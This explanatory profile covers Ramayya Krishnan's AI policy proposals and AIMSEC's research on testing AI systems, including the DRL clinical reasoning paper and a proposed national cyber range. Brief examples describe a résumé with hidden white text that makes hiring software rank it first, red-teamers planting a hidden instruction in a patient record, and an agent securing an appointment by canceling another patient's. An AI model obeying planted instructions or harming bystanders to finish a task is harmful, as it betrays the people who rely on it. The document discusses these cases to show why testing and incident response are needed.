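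**Labels on AI-generated content.** Krishnan also wanted every AI model that produces content to label it, and wanted developers to provide a tool to detect the label. One kind of label is a watermark, a pattern hidden in the content itself. A text model can create one by slightly favoring certain words, so that the tool finds them more often than chance would explain. Another kind is a provenance record, information attached to a file about who or what made it. If an applicant used a chatbot to write a cover letter, the agency could check the letter for a watermark. The software's developer could also leave such letters out of its training data, which mattered to Krishnan because AI-generated data can affect how well a model performs.

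But an applicant could rewrite the letter until the pattern disappeared, or use a downloadable model with the watermarking removed. Krishnan acknowledged that watermarking text was still difficult and that developers would have to keep ahead of people trying to defeat it. *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (Lisinska and Castro, 2024) rejected compulsory labels as neither reasonable nor effective. Omaar preferred to have NIST support provenance records for all content, including work by people. Such records would help a photographer prove where a picture came from. Krishnan's proposal already included provenance technology for AI content.

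The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that consumers would ignore labels if they appeared on every product that used AI, including spellcheckers and search engines. That is a good argument against labeling products, but Krishnan had asked for labels on what AI models produce. The argument would also apply to his proposal if most text and images came to involve some AI, because readers would then learn very little from a label.

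In April 2026, House members reintroduced a bill that would require machine-readable labels on AI-generated images, video and audio, with NIST task forces developing the standards (S&P Global, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026) followed in June and would also require chatbots to disclose that they are AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency*, 2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by late 2026. California passed a law in 2024 that requires large providers to mark AI-generated images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool. That law does not cover text, so it would not help with the cover letter.

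**Audited data documentation.** For high-stakes systems, Krishnan asked for standardized documents about training data, which he compared to nutrition labels. The developer of the hiring software would have to state where it got its data, what rights it had to use them and how it checked them for bias. Data owners could refuse to let developers collect their material or train on material already collected. An independent auditor would check the documents, as accountants check financial statements. The agency would find out before buying the software if it had been trained on ten years of hiring decisions at companies that rarely hired women as engineers.

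Strayer did not want Congress to force companies to reveal source code or sensitive intellectual property, which competitors could copy and attackers could exploit. An auditor would reduce this problem by examining confidential material without publishing it, although Krishnan did not specify how much the public would see. Strayer also said that companies were already publishing "model cards" that describe a system's data, uses and limits, but companies can choose what to include and nobody outside has to check it.

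At the hearing, Krishnan also suggested a compromise between AI developers and artists. He described a University of Chicago technology that invisibly alters a picture so that a model can't learn the artist's style. A developer who wanted the original would then have to buy a license.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary is similar to Krishnan's nutrition label, but the law does not require an independent audit. No federal equivalent appears to have passed.

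**Validation reports.** Krishnan wanted a separate test of each system before anyone used it in a high-stakes setting, because documents about data do not show how a finished system behaves. NIST would write standards for each field, including what to measure and which test data to use. An auditor would then evaluate the system, much as a product-safety laboratory tests appliances. For the hiring software, the auditor might submit applications from 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications. If the software shortlisted 30 men and 21 women, the women's success rate would be 70 percent of the men's. US employment regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign.

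Strayer argued that Congress should first check whether existing laws were adequate. The Civil Rights Act already prohibits discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a computer does the ranking. But a rejected applicant sees only their own result and can't easily tell whether the software discriminates, so a validation report could make the existing law easier to enforce. Strayer also said regulation would not work without agreed standards for measuring risk, preferably international ones. Krishnan told the hearing that NIST could develop such standards through "profiles", versions of the framework for particular uses, and that other countries might adopt them.

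Omaar also objected that transparency can make some systems less accurate, and that AI should meet the same standard as human decisions, which are not always transparent either. The objection about accuracy is a stronger argument against requiring simple, explainable models than against testing a complex one from the outside. To apply the same standard to AI and people, the agency could send the same 200 applications to its human recruiters and compare the results.

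New York City already had a narrower version of this proposal. Since July 2023 it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent audit for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and to publish a summary. The report Krishnan proposed would also cover reliability and apply to other fields, such as health care. Congress does not appear to have required such a report.

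Finally, Krishnan wanted a national team to respond to failures in AI systems already in use. He based the idea on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the government set up after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted the early internet in 1988. The new team would collect incident reports, test AI models, recommend fixes and share them with companies and users. It would also do classified work on threats such as biological weapons.

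Suppose an applicant hid white text in a résumé telling the software to rank it first, and the software did. The agency would report this, and the team would try to reproduce it, find out which other products had the same weakness and warn their makers. A subtler fault, such as a slight bias against older applicants, would be harder to handle, because it might show up only after thousands of decisions and the developer might have to retrain the model to fix it.

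Krishnan thought the government could set up the team quickly at existing federally funded research centers. He named MITRE and the Software Engineering Institute, which houses the original computer team. The institute is part of Carnegie Mellon, so his own university stood to benefit. In late 2023, the institute started an AI security incident response team, which covered part of his plan. Congress does not appear to have created the national body he described, which would have handled failures of every kind.

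## Research on testing AI systems and present roles

Krishnan proposed validation reports to the Senate in 2023. These reports would need tests that predict how an AI system will behave in a clinic or a personnel office, and much of his work since then has been about how to build such tests.

The usual test of an AI model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A program puts the questions to the model and counts the correct replies, which makes it easy to compare models. But a hospital uses a whole system, which includes the model, its instructions, the patient records it can search and the nurse who decides whether to rely on its answers. Any of these can go wrong while the model's benchmark score stays the same.

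Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as scientific experiments, asking what the test measured and which claims the result supports. A high score on medical exam questions supports a claim about medical exam questions, and perhaps little else. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), including Krishnan, tested HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model its developers had trained on medical questions, in *Closing Reasoning Gaps in Clinical Agents with Differential Reasoning Learning*. The model answered 65 percent of one set of exam questions correctly, the best result in the comparison. When it predicted which emergency patients would return and be admitted to the hospital within nine days, it was right 49.5 percent of the time, about the same as chance, since half the patients in the data had returned.

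Many benchmarks also ask each question only once. If a model correctly answers a nurse's question about whether a dose is safe, then changes its answer when she expresses doubt, a one-question test would still count the first answer as a success. Krishnan and Rema Padman, a colleague at Heinz College, helped write two 2025 papers on longer exchanges, both listed in AIMSEC's *Publications*. One surveys research on conversations with language models, and the other, *Firm or Fickle?*, is about whether the models stay consistent from one turn to the next.

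### A testing center with NIST

AIMSEC grew out of earlier cooperation between NIST and Carnegie Mellon. They held a workshop at the university in 2023, and the Block Center worked with NIST on putting the agency's AI Risk Management Framework into practice. It also supported NIST's guidelines on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Block Center to be Key Partner in New AI Cooperative Research Center*.

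On 24 September 2024, NIST awarded Carnegie Mellon University $6 million to set up AIMSEC, through a grant program for measurement research. The university housed the center at Heinz College and made Krishnan its lead research coordinator. He was then also dean of the college and faculty director of the Block Center, one of AIMSEC's main partners. He gave up those two posts in July 2025 but continued at AIMSEC, which now lists him as research director.

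The NIST award lasted at least until the February 2026 paper on emergency patients, in which Liu and colleagues credited it for part of Krishnan's and Padman's work. AIMSEC was still holding events that October. This is good evidence that the center is active, but it doesn't show whether NIST has changed the amount. Even the full $6 million is modest for a center that hopes to work in health, finance, education, transportation and energy.

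AIMSEC's *Our Approach* divides an evaluation into four phases. The first is system scoping. For example, if a hospital wants software to predict which emergency patients will soon return, the hospital and the developers first agree on what the software is for and what data it needs. A tool that helps decide who can go home needs stricter limits than one that chooses patients for a follow-up call.

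The developers then test the model on old records of patients whose outcomes are known, to find out whether it is worth developing further. In the next stage, red teaming, doctors and technical experts might give the software contradictory notes or a record containing a hidden instruction to the model. Finally, the hospital tries the system in daily use. Only this field test can reveal, for example, that nurses have begun to ignore the warnings because there are too many.

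AIMSEC wants developers to think about testing much earlier than they usually do. It calls this "shifting left" because project timelines run from left to right. Developers who plan early can design the software to keep a record of the notes behind each prediction, which might be hard to add later. Early planning should also make tests cheaper to repeat, which matters because developers keep changing models and data. A hospital could finish a six-month field test just as the developer replaced the model.

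### Differential Reasoning Learning

The paper on emergency patients is mainly about Differential Reasoning Learning (DRL), a method for improving a model's reasoning. Jinsong Liu of Weill Cornell Medicine is the first of its six authors, Krishnan the third and Padman the fourth. They posted it in February 2026, six months before AIMSEC publicized the work.

Liu and colleagues start from the problem that a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason. In one of their cases, a model correctly predicted that a patient with urinary retention would not return, but its reasoning mentioned laboratory results that were not in the record, an error that a test scoring only answers would miss.

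DRL first has a small model work through a training case and write out its reasoning. A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, turns that text into a graph. The points on the graph are facts, possible diagnoses and actions such as tests or treatments, and the arrows between them show relationships such as a fact supporting a diagnosis. Gemini makes another graph from a better explanation of the same case, which may come from a doctor, a clinical guideline or a stronger model.

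Gemini then compares the two graphs and looks for missing points, invented points and wrong connections. An error about a fact has a weight of 1, an error about a diagnosis 1.5 and an error about an action 2. For example, in the case of an elderly woman who has fallen, the small model might omit that she lives alone, fail to suggest checking what help she has at home, and propose a stroke without evidence. The missing fact and the missing action would count for 1 + 2 = 3, and the invented diagnosis for 1.5.

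A language model turns the list of errors into a short lesson, such as "In geriatric fall cases, explicitly assess social support." The software stores these lessons and searches them by keyword when a new patient arrives. It adds the most relevant ones, up to ten in the experiments, to the small model's instructions. The small model never changes, so a hospital can read the lessons and delete a bad one.

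The team tested DRL on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, two models that are small by current standards, with about 8 billion parameters each. They used 100 test questions on sepsis, chest pain and stroke from each of two collections of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The return-visit task used 436 cases from a large city emergency department. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

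| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 70.2 | 62.8 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3-8B with DRL | 72.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 51.2 | 52.2 | 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with DRL | 53.6 | 56.6 | 65.2 |

On the exam questions, DRL added between 2 and 4.5 correct answers per hundred. That is too little to mean much, especially as the table uses whichever number of lessons worked best. The improvement on return visits is far larger, but most of it is possible without DRL. Qwen3-8B scored 77.8 percent when the team gave it three solved cases, compared with 80.0 percent for three lessons. Simple examples therefore account for about 21 of the 24 points the model gained. Lessons take up less space than whole cases, though, and ten solved cases would not fit into the model's instructions.

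Doctors' explanations also made little difference. With ten lessons, Qwen3-8B scored 81.3 percent when doctors had helped explain the training cases and 80.9 percent when they had not. This is encouraging for small hospitals, whose doctors have little time to write explanations.

The 81 percent figure comes from a sample in which the team chose equal numbers of patients who did and did not return. The software's warnings would be much less reliable in an ordinary emergency department, where far fewer patients return. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients return and are admitted, and that the software is right 81 percent of the time for both groups. It would catch about 16 of the 20, but it would also flag about 186 patients who would not return, so only 8 percent of its warnings would be correct. That might be accurate enough for choosing whom to call after discharge, but not for deciding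 whom to keep in the hospital.

Three clinicians reviewed the reasoning and mostly agreed with DRL's corrections. But they found that in one case DRL had marked a correct prediction as wrong, and in others it had missed weaknesses that they noticed. Because DRL uses one language model to judge another, the judging model also needs to be tested.

AIMSEC announced in August 2026 that DRL helps smaller models reach "up to 86% of a large model's performance on clinical tasks", which could make AI affordable for rural hospitals. The percentage is relative to the large model's score, so if the large model got 90 of 100 cases right, a small model at 86 percent of that level would get about 77. The main results in the February paper compare DRL only with other models of about 8 billion parameters, so they can't be the source of the figure. AIMSEC named neither the large model nor the tasks in its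 summary, and "up to" suggests that 86 percent was the best of several results.

### Shared tools and a national network

In September 2026 AIMSEC released MARS (Model-Agnostic Rigorous Sandbox), an open-source environment for testing AI systems. It works with models from different makers and runs software in a closed space where it can't affect anything outside. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. Because the MARS code is public, another laboratory can inspect the test and run it again. AIMSEC presented MARS as the work of the whole center, not of Krishnan individually.

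He also shares the credit for a workshop that AIMSEC and Microsoft Research held on 22 and 23 October 2026. It was planned for 120 people from universities, companies, government and civil society, who were to define common standards for evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Agents are harder to evaluate than chatbots because a good result can hide a bad step. For example, an agent asked for the earliest appointment at a clinic might get it by canceling another patient's.

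Microsoft also sells AI agents, so it has an interest in how strict the standards are. The same concern applies to outside testers who depend on AI companies for access or money. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with such testers while people questioned the testers' independence and the state of the science.

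Krishnan's own views are clearer in *A National Federated Agentic Cyber Range*, an October 2026 policy memo he wrote with Eric Heim and Vyas Sekar. A cyber range is an isolated copy of a computer network for practicing attacks and defenses. The three proposed a national network of accredited sites that would evaluate software safely under shared rules. "Agentic" presumably refers to AI agents, which could be the software under test or carry out the attacks.

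The network would support organizations that can't afford their own tests. For instance, a rural hospital could send in its new scheduling software before connecting it to patient records. Testers at the site would install it on a copy of the hospital's network and try to break in. If they found a way to steal records, they would confirm and report it so the maker could fix the fault for every customer.

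The sites would pass verified findings to GOLD EAGLE, which AIMSEC mentions but does not explain, and to VINCE, a web platform where people who find software flaws can work with the software's makers to fix them. VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon team that Krishnan had used as the model for his 2023 proposal for responding to AI failures. His university would again have a role in a plan he recommended.

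AIMSEC did not name an operator, an accrediting body or a source of funding when it announced the memo. These choices would largely determine whether anyone could trust the results. If software makers paid for the tests and could choose the site, they would have a reason to pick the most lenient one. Public funding would avoid this problem, but Congress or an agency would have to provide it every year.

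The copied networks would also have to resemble real ones. Simon Vernon of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, said that cyber ranges can often feel "static", according to Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026). Software that is safe on a tidy copy may fail on a hospital network with twenty-year-old machines. A network that collected unfixed flaws from across the country would also be an attractive target for hackers.

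### Failures that many users share

A test of one system can miss a danger that appears only when many organizations depend on the same model. *Professor Ramayya Krishnan*, a biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), says he studies "systemic errors arising from correlated risks in AI systems". The biography gives no results from this research.

If 100 hospitals each use software with a 5 percent chance of missing a new illness, an average of five hospitals will miss it. If the failures are independent, the number will rarely be above ten. If all the hospitals use one model that fails everywhere at once, there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 will miss the illness and a 95 percent chance that none will.

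Most real cases lie between these extremes. If there are *n* users, each fails with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two failures is *ρ*, the variance of the number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number typically differs from its average. For the 100 hospitals, it is about 2 when *ρ* is 0, 10 when *ρ* is 0.2 and 22 when *ρ* is 1. So even a weak correlation makes a very bad day much more likely, although the average stays at five.

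Testing each hospital's software separately would give 5 percent every time and would not measure *ρ*. Testers would have to give all the systems the same cases and check whether they failed on the same ones. Buying from different companies helps only partly, because their products may use the same underlying model or similar training data. DRL could also link failures across hospitals if hundreds of them let Gemini write their lessons and Gemini misjudged the same illness for all of them. A national testing network could compare failures across many products, but if every site ran identical tests, all the sites would miss the same faults.

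### Roles in late 2026

Krishnan's main posts are his professorship and his position at AIMSEC. Carnegie Mellon University reported in April 2026 that he and Anand Rao, a professor of applied data science and AI, had also helped Major Gabrielle Nesburg with a military prototype that uses AI agents in planning intelligence for cyber defense. The university still called him dean in that report, nine months after Martin succeeded him.

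The Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, where he studied, lists him as a "Member" but gives no starting date or duties. This entry, too, describes him as dean, so it may be out of date and is weak evidence that he currently holds an advisory post.

| Role | Dates |
|---|---|
| Cooper Professor of management science and information systems at Carnegie Mellon | Since 1999; title confirmed in April 2026 |
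| Research director, AIMSEC | Lead research coordinator from September 2024; research director as of October 2026 |
| Member, Centre for Responsible AI, IIT Madras | On the center's website in 2026; starting date and current status unclear |
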